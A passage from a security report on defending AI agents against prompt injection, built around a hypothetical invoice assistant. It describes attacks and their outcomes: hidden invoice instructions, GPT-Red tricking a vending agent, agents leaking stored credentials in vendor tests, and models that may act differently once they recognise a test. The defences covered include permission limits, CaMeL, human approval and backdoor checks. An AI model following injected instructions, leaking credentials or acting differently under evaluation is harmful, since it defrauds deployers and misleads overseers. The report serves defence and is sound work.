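Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attackers in these tests. They assumed that an attacker has plenty of computing power, and they gave the automated attack on detectors the detector's confidence score after each try. An outsider emailing invoices to a company would not see the score and usually would not see what the assistant did. Keeping the defence's design secret offered limited protection. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when they took no account of how it worked and 95% when the attacker knew everything about it.

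Nasr and colleagues used the test from each defence's original paper where they could, and they warn that the results are not necessarily comparable. The 71% for one detector therefore does not show that it is the best of the 12. The study does support the use of adaptive tests, since low attack success rates on fixed sets of attacks had given very little indication of how well these defences would withstand adaptive attacks. Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend that people who propose a mitigation also try to break it.

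### Training against an automated attacker

Nasr and colleagues left open the possibility that training could help. They pointed to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed but training against an attacker that kept improving gave some real protection, though only against the kinds of attack used in training.

OpenAI has since applied this idea to language models. It trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, rewarding it for success, and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train the models that OpenAI releases. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from an earlier indirect prompt injection competition. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%.

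That is roughly the reverse of what Nasr and colleagues found. The human figures measure different things, since Nasr and colleagues pooled the results of hundreds of people. Still, automated attackers have clearly improved since October 2025, and tests in which a small team tries to break a defence by hand now look weaker than they did.

GPT-Red has also worked outside a benchmark. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into selling a $100 item for 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct attack that imitates a model's own reasoning, like the attack Ye and colleagues used to explain why role labels fail. This class succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026.

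This is good evidence that training can sharply reduce a known weakness, but weaker evidence about undiscovered ones. An attack class that succeeds just under 10% of the time would still be useful to an attacker who can send a hundred invoices.

### The rates that developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both published prompt injection results in 2026. The table gives attack success rates, some converted from OpenAI's figures for the share of attacks its model resisted.

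| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% with 1 attempt, 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% with 1 attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
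| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026 update) | OpenAI's own tests | 0.05% direct, 3.77% indirect |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's own tests | 0.01% direct, 0.21% indirect |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 8.5% |

Gray Swan is a security company that develops attacks on AI systems and runs competitions, called arenas, to find them. Its benchmarks are the closest to an independent comparison in the table, although the developers whose models it tested released these results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the November 2025 results, in which models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%.

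The figures for Opus 4.6 come from the technology news site VentureBeat, which said in February 2026 that Anthropic was the only AI developer publishing numbers in this detail. Anthropic broke its results down by type of task, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. Buyers of Google's models had to rely on outside comparisons for similar figures.

Anthropic's later models have done better. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external benchmark by Gray Swan. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the same card, gives 0.41% for injection attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark.

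OpenAI's improvement was largest on its own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in one generation, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of what it had been. On Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, the failure rate for the same two models fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a third of what it had been.

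The second figure probably better reflects how much the model improved against attacks in general. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and then used GPT-Red to generate the internal test attacks, so Astra had practised against much the same attacker. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, but it mentions no similar precaution in its description of the injection tests.

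OpenAI adds that its training is meant to keep the model able to do legitimate tasks, but it doesn't report a measure of this with the injection results. This is a serious omission for deployers, because a model can score perfectly on an injection test by ignoring everything in an email. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting robustness and accuracy together for this reason. A mitigation that improves one but worsens the other may be acceptable for a public chatbot but make an accounts assistant unusable.

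Both companies released newer models in November 2026, so the September figures no longer describe their best ones. Resistance does not always improve with a new version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the November card by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that jailbreak resistance had regressed in those models before OpenAI adjusted them. Jailbreak tests differ from indirect injection tests, but the regression is a reason for a company to check the card for the exact version it plans to use.

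### Six results for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol shows why figures from different tests cannot be ranked against each other. OpenAI and others have published at least six results for how well it resists instructions it should not follow:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Result |
|---|---|
| Connectors, June 2026 | Perfect score of 1.000 |
| Function calling, June 2026 | Score of 0.910 |
| OpenAI's direct attacks, August 2026 | Attacks succeeded 0.05% of the time |
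| OpenAI's indirect attacks, August 2026 | Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | At least one success within 15 attempts in 27.0% of cases |
| Simulated message board | Model followed improper instructions in 52% of runs |

NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, pointed out the difference between the first two rows. In both, OpenAI tested instructions that reach the model through connected software. A buyer who saw only the connector score would think the problem was solved. OpenAI has since dropped its older tests of connectors and function calling because recent models scored too close to perfect for the tests to be useful.

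OpenAI reported the test in the last row under alignment, among tests of how agents communicate, rather than as a prompt injection test. It gave the model a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board, where messages encouraged the model to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-6 Astra never followed them. By the definitions that Vassilev and colleagues use, a third-party message that redirects an agent looks very much like indirect prompt injection, so a company that read only the injection chapter of the card would have missed Sol's worst result.

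The results vary because the tests differ in several ways. OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over individual attempts, while Gray Swan's 27.0% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Attempts against Opus 4.6 never succeeded in Anthropic's coding test but often did when the model was operating a screen, so the setting can matter more than the model. Added safeguards also affect the results. OpenAI says it tested Astra with safeguards on in the Gray Swan comparison but does not say whether it did the same for Sol, so some of the improvement could come from the safeguards.

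Results also depend on the choice of attacks. A test may use attacks that defeated last year's models, which a newer model may have seen in training, or attacks designed for the model under test. OpenAI said it had repeatedly revised the message board test to bring out bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly warns that the much smaller August figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach.

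Testers often use another model to judge whether each attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found such automatic raters unreliable enough that they checked all their successful attacks by hand. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The November card quoted by thezvi reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

Vassilev and colleagues call results in this field "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. Results from the same test can still be compared. OpenAI ran the same indirect attacks on the three models in the GPT-5.6 family and reported success rates of 3.77% for Sol, the flagship, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the fastest. The most capable model was therefore slightly the easiest to redirect, which is useful to a company choosing among the three. The company would learn almost nothing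 from comparing Luna's 2.94% with Fable 5's 0.41%, because Anthropic's figure is for coding and comes from different attacks.

### A useful layer or a false boundary

Security specialists disagree about how reassuring these results are. Those who value the defences as one layer among several can point to falling attack success rates on tests that stayed the same between models. Safeguards also reduced the rate for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, even against 200 attempts. Most attackers lack a laboratory's budget, and a criminal who sends the same crude message to thousands of companies will fail more often against a trained model with a detector in front of it.

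Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors as supplementary assurance within defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can catch what another misses. Besides blocking attacks, a detector can raise an alert that leads someone to a compromised supplier's mailbox, and the company can investigate a log of failed attempts. Vassilev and colleagues also list limits on the number of queries, which make each new attempt harder.

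Critics accept the lower rates but question how much security they provide. A model that resists 99.79% of attacks does not offer the guarantee that a parameterized query does, because an attacker can ignore failed attempts and needs only one success. Sending another email costs almost nothing. An attacker may also try a thousand companies once each, so that no single company sees an unusual number of attempts.

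In release coverage quoted by HackerDNA, OWASP's project leads say they want designers to build systems so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". OpenAI seems to have moved in the same direction. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that in March the company compared prompt injection to social engineering, in which people manipulate employees by lying to them. Employers do not expect training to make employees impossible to fool, so they limit what any one person can approve. OpenAI also acknowledged, according to Lang, that sophisticated attempts succeeded about half the time before its security countermeasures came into play.

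The sceptics' strongest concern is that a manager who reads that an assistant resists 99.79% of attacks may stop requiring a person to approve payments. The company could then be worse off than with a weaker model and an approval step. The test results don't justify removing that step, because they measure how often a model obeyed injected instructions, not how much money it could move when it did.

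Specifying what the model can do resolves much of the disagreement. For an assistant that only drafts summaries, an occasional successful injection may be tolerable, and cutting the rate by two thirds is worthwhile. For one that can change supplier records and send money unchecked, all of the published rates are too high if an attacker can retry. In both cases the layers are worth having if the false alarms are manageable, but they do not justify giving the model more access.

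## Limiting what a deceived system can do

Because current defences do not stop every injected instruction, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that deployers assume a model with access to sensitive data may leak it, and that a model able to take harmful actions may take them. Deployers then protect the system by limiting what the model can reach, and ordinary software can enforce those limits whatever the model outputs.

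This is also the main advice of OWASP's 2026 list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP tells developers to give the model as few tools as possible, each with few functions and narrow permissions. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes excessive agency's rise in the ranking to both the experts' vote and the incident data.

### The assistant's permissions

Suppose the invoice assistant's developer was in a hurry and gave its connector an administrator's login to the accounting system. Everything worked on the first day, and nobody checked the permissions again.

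| What the assistant can reach | As installed | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts mailbox | Read everything, send to anyone | Read the invoices folder |
| Orders and contracts | Read all, including other departments' | Read those of the supplier it is paying |
| Supplier records | Read and edit, including bank details | Read |
| Payments | Draft, approve and send | Draft |
| Web | Any address | None |
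| Memory | Save any note | Save notes that a clerk has confirmed |

Applying least privilege means moving each row from the middle column to the right-hand one. A hidden instruction in an invoice to change a supplier's bank details then fails, however persuasive it is, because the assistant's login cannot edit those details.

The payments row matters most. In a Help Net Security interview, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax makes the same separation for an agent that manages computer infrastructure. The agent can propose a change but needs a separate permission to apply it, and the change goes through the same review as a human engineer's.

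An instruction that gets into the assistant's saved notes returns in every later session, even after someone deletes the invoice that carried it. A guide by a writer at the security company Sophos, published by SC Media, therefore recommends logging each new note as a security event.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent whose work varies. A general office assistant might need the calendar on Monday and the payroll system on Tuesday, so its developer cannot list its permissions in advance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), asks the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not predictable. The available controls can also be too coarse. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) warns that a plain API key (a password that one program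 uses to call another) often gives access to everything a service offers. If the accounting system issues only such keys, the company needs extra software in front of it to allow lookups and block edits.

### Whose login the agent uses

Many people let an agent use their own account. NIST's post lists this among the practices that undermine agent security, since the logs then record the agent's actions under the user's name, including actions the user may not know about. Thakker proposes giving every agent its own identity. If an agent works for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both the agent and the person are allowed to do. An agent that works for the whole business, such as one that sorts support tickets, uses only its own identity.

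The invoice assistant could fit either description. If it processes the whole morning's post unattended, it acts on behalf of the business. If a clerk asks it to look into one disputed bill, it should lose access to anything that clerk cannot see.

An agent with access to credentials can leak them. Okta, which sells identity software, tested agents built on the open-source platform OpenClaw. According to SC Media's *Phishing the agent*, researchers asked one agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it entered all its stored credentials, including passwords and an access token, into a visible field. Another refused to reveal a token in a chat but then posted a screenshot that showed it. A third handed over a token and afterwards advised the researchers to cancel it. These were a vendor's demonstrations and do not measure how often agents leak credentials, but in each case the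 model identified the risk too late or not at all.

The usual remedy is a proxy, a separate program that holds the credential and attaches it to the agent's requests, so the model never receives it. Thakker points out that this can recreate the confused deputy problem, because a proxy that attaches credentials to any request will also attach them to requests from a hijacked agent. If the agent can also choose the address, it can make the proxy send the credential to an attacker's server.

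SC Media describes a stricter arrangement called sealed tools. The agent chooses a tool and fills in a few values, and a separate program makes the actual call to a fixed address in a fixed format. For the invoice assistant, a sealed tool might accept a supplier number and return that supplier's record. An injected instruction could still make the assistant look up the wrong supplier, but it could not send the request to a different address.

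### Checks on each action

Permissions decide which tools an agent has. A second layer checks each tool call and decides whether the agent may use that tool with those values at that moment. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance for companies that already run agents from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They call default-deny at the tool call, where software refuses every call unless a rule allows it, the most critical pattern in agent security. They name two existing programs that can evaluate such rules, Cedar and Open Policy Agent.

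The accounts department could allow the assistant to draft a payment only if all of these hold:

- the receiving account is the one in the supplier's record;
- an open purchase order exists, and the amount is no more than what remains on it;
- nobody has already paid an invoice with that number.

A program can check each condition without understanding language, but the rules have to take their facts from places the attacker cannot write to. A rule that compared the receiving account with the account printed on the invoice would approve payment to any account an attacker had put there.

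Rittenhouse and Johnson apply the same reasoning to retrieval. A company might use the system prompt to tell its assistant to show users only what they have clearance to see, but someone can persuade the model to ignore that instruction. They would run each search under the user's own permissions and filter the results before any text reaches the model, so that a document the clerk cannot open never enters the input. This prevents an injected instruction from making the assistant retrieve payroll files from the company archive. It does not block the malicious invoice itself, which the clerk is allowed to read.

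Blocking outbound channels limits theft if the model has already read something confidential. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend filters that remove personal data from outgoing text, and Thakker also covers less obvious channels, such as web address parameters and software package installation. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, needed such a channel to get data out of the company.

Some tasks require a channel that can also leak data. A bank transfer, for example, carries a short reference that the recipient can read, so an assistant that writes the reference can send a supplier a few words of anything it has seen. The company can prevent this by having ordinary code copy the invoice number into the field.

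The checks also give warning of a possible attack. An invoice assistant that normally has one refused call a week and then has twenty in an hour has probably read malicious instructions. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose suspending an agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm, and recording every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter.

### The Rule of Two

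In October 2025, Meta published a rule of thumb for these decisions called the Agents Rule of Two. As SC Media summarises it, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems, and it can change things outside itself. The rule generalises developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally that makes data theft possible. The Rule of Two also covers agents that damage or spend something.

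The invoice assistant has all three properties. It reads strangers' emails, can see the accounts, and drafts payments. It has to read the emails to do its job. Without access to the accounts, it could copy the details from an invoice onto a form but could not compare them with the order. Without the ability to draft payments, it could still make the comparison and show it to a clerk, who would then enter the payment by hand. This last option gives up the least, although it leaves the clerk with more work. Meta recommends human supervision for agents that need all three properties.

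The rule is easy for an engineer to remember and apply in a meeting, but it is crude. An agent without sensitive access can still do damage if it follows strangers' instructions and can act, for instance by posting abuse from the company's account. "Untrusted input" also includes some of the company's own data, such as supplier records, because suppliers wrote some of the text in them.

Splitting one agent into two does not automatically satisfy the rule either. If one agent reads invoices and sends a written summary to a second that drafts payments, the second is reading text that a stranger may have influenced. The split helps only if very little information can pass between them.

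### One model that reads and one that acts

Vassilev and colleagues suggest two ways to arrange such a split: several models with different permissions, or letting a model deal with untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023, combines them. For an invoice it would work like this:

1. The clerk asks the system to process a particular invoice.
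2. A privileged model, which can use tools, reads only the clerk's request and decides on the steps.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the supplier number, order number and amount.
4. Ordinary code stores these values and gives the privileged model only their labels. The model can direct that "the amount" goes into the payment draft without ever seeing the figure.

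An instruction hidden in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model, which can only return values. The privileged model never receives the instruction, so it cannot follow it, and untrusted text does not affect which steps the system takes.

The hidden sentence can still make the quarantined model return a false amount or, if the form has a field for it, a false bank account. The privileged model would then carry out the correct steps using the false data.

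### CaMeL and the AgentDojo benchmark

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a design that addresses part of that gap. CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged one writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy.

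An invoice assistant built this way could have a policy that the account on a payment must come from the supplier's record. If a fraudulent email led the quarantined model to return another account, that value would be labelled as coming from the email. The interpreter would then refuse the call or ask the clerk, even if neither model had detected the fraud.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues later used for their adaptive attacks. The benchmark has 97 tasks, such as managing email, booking travel and using a bank account, and 629 security tests. It measures both how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed, so a defence cannot score well just by making the agent refuse tasks.

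CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

CaMeL's provable guarantee is a different kind of evidence from an attack success rate. The protection from marking untrusted text depends on how the model responds to an attack's wording. In CaMeL, the model that chooses the actions does not read that wording, so rewording the attack cannot change its choices. The guarantee therefore also holds for wordings that nobody has tried yet.

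This protection also depends on the interpreter having no bugs and on someone having written the right policies. A policy that does not check for duplicate invoices, for example, will allow them. The protection covers the actions an agent takes but not the text a user reads, so an injected email can still make the agent summarize that email falsely. Knowing where a value came from also does not show that it is correct. The amount on an invoice has to come from the invoice, which may itself be wrong.

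Some tasks are lost by design because the privileged model has to plan before the outside text is read. It therefore struggles with requests such as "do whatever the supplier asks in this email". An attacker would most like a clerk to make that request, and clerks will make it because suppliers routinely ask for reasonable things.

Later designs are meant to recover some of this flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes Fides, which also labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality and uses software to enforce policies on the labels. Its planner can still choose steps as results arrive, and it can hide untrusted values in variables so that they don't affect later decisions. The researchers also tested Fides on AgentDojo, where it completed a broad range of tasks with security guarantees.

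Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict, since they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also alter what was on the screen to push the agent down a legitimate but unwanted branch. A company whose accounting software has no programming interface would face both problems, and might do better to switch to software that has one.

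### What people approve

Almost every source that gives advice on agents recommends that a person approve important actions, though how well this works depends on how much attention that person pays. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend sending high-impact actions to a human checkpoint however confident the system is, and letting low-impact ones run unattended when confidence is high.

NIST expects that attention to run out, a problem it calls consent fatigue. Its post compares the problem to an established attack on logins, in which a thief who has a password triggers one confirmation request after another until the victim taps "allow" to make them stop. An agent that asks permission at every step trains its user to do the same. NIST argues this by analogy and gives no measurements for agents.

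The available measurements support this. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the permission requests it showed them. That figure does not prove carelessness, because most requests from a coding agent are harmless and should be approved. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), an older study of phone users, did measure attention. It found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested while they installed it, and that 3% of respondents to an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. The share who pay attention should be higher among accounts clerks, who are paid to check payments, but it is unlikely to be 100%.

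Human review becomes less reliable as the number of payments grows. If the assistant drafts 150 payments a day and a clerk spends 20 seconds on each, the checking takes 50 minutes, and by the hundredth payment the clerk is probably looking only at the supplier's name. The company could let its software approve payments that exactly match an order and a delivery, up to a modest amount, and send the clerk the remaining dozen, which would include nearly all the unusual ones.

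A clerk who sees only the assistant's summary may be approving text the attacker wrote. The software should fetch the account from the supplier record and the amount from the purchase order directly, and show both on the approval screen next to an image of the original invoice. A request to change bank details still needs the usual telephone call.

To reduce the number of requests, NIST also mentions having the user approve a "flight plan" of intended actions at the start. This suits CaMeL-like designs, where the plan exists before the agent reads any outside text. With an ordinary agent, text in an invoice might change the plan after the clerk has approved it.

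NIST also warns about requests that the system makes to the user. Connectors built on the Model Context Protocol can ask the user for more information during a task, and a hijacked agent could use this feature to ask for a password. The protocol's documentation warns against using it for sensitive information. A clerk who knows that the assistant never needs a password can refuse any such request.

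### What an injected invoice could still achieve

Suppose the company has done all of this, so the assistant can only draft payments, software checks each draft, a quarantined model reads the invoices, and a clerk sees the exceptions.

The company ordered 500 steel sheets at €40 each, and 400 have arrived, so it owes €16,000. The supplier's invoice contains a hidden sentence that leads the quarantined model to output 500 sheets and €20,000. The account is the one on file, the order is open, and the amount equals what remains on the order, so the draft passes every rule in the list above. A clerk who glances at it sees a familiar supplier and a figure that matches the purchase order, and the company overpays by €4,000.

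Comparing the invoice with the warehouse's delivery record would catch this, and accounts departments made that comparison long before AI. The warehouse staff write the record, so the supplier's invoice cannot alter it. The check works less well for services such as consulting, which have no delivery record, so the manager who hired the consultant has to confirm the hours.

An instruction could also cause smaller harms. It could make the model misread the due date and delay a payment, put an expense in the wrong category, or return nonsense so that an invoice goes to the clerk's pile. An ordinary false or badly printed invoice could cause the same problems, and the same checks catch them in either case.

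The measures also limit who can profit from an attack. Money can go only to accounts on file, so a stranger who can send an email can no longer divert a payment to their own account, as might have happened before. Only existing suppliers can gain, or someone who has already got an account onto a supplier's record by other means. The company knows its suppliers and can deduct a wrongly paid €4,000 from the next bill.

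### NIST's identity tenets and the Agent Control Standard

Two documents from autumn 2026 are meant to put these practices into a form organisations can share. Booth (2026), with co-authors from NIST and MITRE, set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on NIST's cybersecurity blog on 27 October. The project behind the tenets had received more than 600 responses to its concept paper.

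Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are higher. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and its actions should be logged in a record it cannot alter. NIST adds that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy requires combining several of the principles.

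The accounts department can use the tenets as a sound list of questions for an agent's vendor, but they provide few answers it could audit. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet every tenet, and it has yet to publish the practice guide, which will include example systems built in its laboratory from commercial products. Organisations also decide how strictly to apply the tenets, based on the risk of each transaction. No later draft will remove the limits of identity controls, because an assistant with a perfect identity and exactly the right permissions could still draft the €20,000 payment, and the log would accurately record it.

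The Agent Control Standard instead starts with enforcement while the agent runs. In OWASP's 2 September announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, called for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. A common standard could let a company write its payment rules once and keep them when it changes agents, avoiding the current cost of rewriting them.

The standard is only at version 0.1, a starting point. OWASP's announcement includes no test results and names no product that implements the standard, so a buyer can ask a vendor for little more than a stated intention to adopt it. Writing the standard into a contract would be unwise before the text settles. Even with a finished version, which would provide a way to enforce rules, the company would still have to know to include the rule about delivery records.

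### How far products have got

In August 2026 SC Media's guide reported that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. It also found no production-ready implementation of CaMeL. The writer works for a security vendor, and most of the examples are coding tools, so the finding is weaker evidence about specialised business software. Several open-source projects implemented parts of the sealed-tools idea, but the writer found none that combined them.

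Sandboxing was the most developed of these measures. A sandbox restricts the process an agent runs in to certain files and network addresses. Most agent products included one, though users often had to switch it on. OpenClaw's documentation described its sandbox as an imperfect boundary that still limits the damage. A sandbox does not restrict the agent's legitimate tools, so one around the invoice assistant would protect the rest of the company's computers but would not stop the wrong payment.

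Adoption has been slow because people buy general agents for their ability to change plans when they read something unexpected, and these designs remove that ability. SC Media's guide mentions pilot projects that failed because their agents had too little freedom to be useful.

Invoice processing loses much less because its steps are the same every morning, so the company does not need a model to plan them. A programmer could write the sequence once in ordinary code and use a model only to read each invoice and fill in the form. That would give the company most of CaMeL's protection against a hijacked plan without waiting for a vendor. The clerks could no longer ask the assistant for something new, which some of them would miss.

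## Checking third-party models, data and tools

The accounts department's payment rules apply to the actions the model requests. They do not restrict the software around the model, such as the library that fills the assistant's templates, and they cannot show whether the model has a backdoor. The company therefore has to check the components themselves, mostly with ordinary software security methods.

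### NIST's supplier actions

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) lists numbered suggested actions under the outcomes of the AI RMF. Those on suppliers are under Govern 6.1 (policies on third parties), Govern 6.2 (plans for third-party failures), Map 4.1 (risks of components), Manage 3.1 (third-party resources) and Manage 3.2 (pre-trained models). The last column below is this report's judgment of whether an auditor could check each action from its wording alone. NIST does not rate the actions this way.

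| Action | What the company would do | Auditable as written? |
|---|---|---|
| GV-6.1-004 | Put security requirements, quality standards and expectations about the origin of content into contracts | Yes, though the company sets the requirements |
| GV-6.1-005 | Assess suppliers by use case and monitor them for anomalies and unauthorised changes | Partly; no frequency or threshold |
| GV-6.1-006 | Include contract clauses that let it evaluate a supplier's processes | Yes |
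| GV-6.1-007 | List every third party with access to its content, and keep lists of approved technologies and providers | Yes |
| GV-6.1-008 | Record third parties' changes to content, with sources and times | Yes |
| GV-6.1-009 | Extend purchasing checks to AI, including a search of incident or vulnerability databases | The search, yes; the rest, partly |
| GV-6.2-002 | Document incidents that involve third-party data and systems | Yes |
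| GV-6.2-003 | Write response plans for third-party incidents, assign responsibility and rehearse | Yes, apart from how often |
| GV-6.2-004 | Have a policy on continuous monitoring of third-party systems | The policy, yes; what to monitor, no |
| GV-6.2-007 | Seek contracts that assign liability and require notice of serious incidents | Yes |
| MP-4.1-007 | Re-evaluate models built on third-party models | Only that an evaluation took place |
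| MG-3.1-001 | Apply its own risk tolerance to third-party data and models | No |
| MG-3.1-002 | Test for value-chain risks such as data poisoning and malware | No; NIST gives no test or pass mark |
| MG-3.1-003 | Reassess risks after fine-tuning, after adding retrieval, or for a use outside the initial tests | Only that a reassessment took place |
| MG-3.1-005 | Review system cards and model cards | Only that someone read them |
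| MG-3.2-002 | Document how it adapted a pre-trained model | Yes |
| MG-3.2-003 | Document the pre-trained model's training data and training process | Yes, if the developer discloses them |
| MG-3.2-009 | Retire or retrain models that perform outside set limits | Yes, once the company has set limits |

Most of the remaining actions under these headings concern copyright, acceptable use, content moderation and fallbacks.

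An auditor can check the contract actions most easily, because a contract either has a clause or lacks it. But much of the invoice assistant came without a contract. The company downloaded the model and the template library under open licences, and their developers never agreed to report incidents or let customers inspect anything. The company therefore has to check these parts itself.

MG-3.1-002 is the action closest to that need, but it is among the vaguest. NIST lists data poisoning and malware alongside labour practices and geopolitical alignment, and does not specify how to test for them. A company could run a virus scanner over the model file and reasonably say that it had tested for value-chain risks.

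MP-4.1-007 applies to the company because it fine-tuned a third-party model on its invoices. The company could comply by measuring how accurately the tuned model reads totals, but that would not reveal a backdoor. MG-3.2-002 is more useful because NIST adds that access to the original model helps with debugging. If the assistant starts behaving oddly on one supplier's invoices, the engineers can run them through both versions to see whether the behaviour was already in the downloaded model.

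Other organisations have tried to match NIST's actions to controls that can be checked. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, maps the actions in NIST's AI 600-1 to its own controls. Under the first few governance outcomes, most of the actions only "intersect with" a control, and the action on factors for setting risk tiers has no matching control. An auditor would therefore need the company's own written procedures as well as NIST's action numbers.

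### What each technical check can catch

OWASP's supply-chain entries and the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues include some of the methods that the Profile leaves out. Each check works against some attacks but not others.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | A file or web page that changed after the publisher computed the hash | Content that was bad from the start |
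| Signature | A substitute from someone who lacks the signing key | A dishonest developer, a stolen key, a hijacked build system |
| Pinned version | A malicious update | A bad version that the company has already pinned |
| Component inventory | Nothing directly; it shows which systems contain a known bad component | Anything missing from the list |
| Scan of model files | Malicious code stored alongside the weights | A backdoor in the weights |
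| Filtering of training data | Poisoned documents that look unusual | Poisoned documents that resemble the rest |
| Search for backdoors | Model poisoning, and the effects of data poisoning | Triggers that the search does not find |
| Treating the model as untrusted | Nothing directly; it limits the harm from any bad output | False output within the permitted limits |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. For datasets that consist of web addresses, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers release hashes and that developers verify their downloads against them, because the pages may have changed by the time of the download. Honest edits also change the hash, so a developer who rejects every mismatch will lose some good pages.

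A developer signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signer may still have trained a backdoor into the model or unknowingly signed a poisoned file. A signature also doesn't show how an adapter will change the model's behaviour, so Tom Spring overstates what signed adapters can do in an SC Media article about OWASP's earlier supply-chain advice. He describes them, along with an AI bill of materials and scans of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), as modest steps that give confidence that nobody has already compromised the model.

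Pinning means installing one exact version of a component instead of whichever is latest. It works best with a hash, so that nobody can swap the contents under the same version number. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions regularly. NIST's supplier actions don't include pinning, but they do include monitoring for unauthorised changes.

In GV-1.6-003, NIST suggests that an inventory entry record a system's sources, signatures, versions, known problems and underlying models. This information is most useful when someone reports that a particular version is malicious. Under GV-1.6-002, organisations can define exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software. A company that applies the exemption broadly could leave out the assistant in its email program, which processes more text from outsiders than almost any other software it runs.

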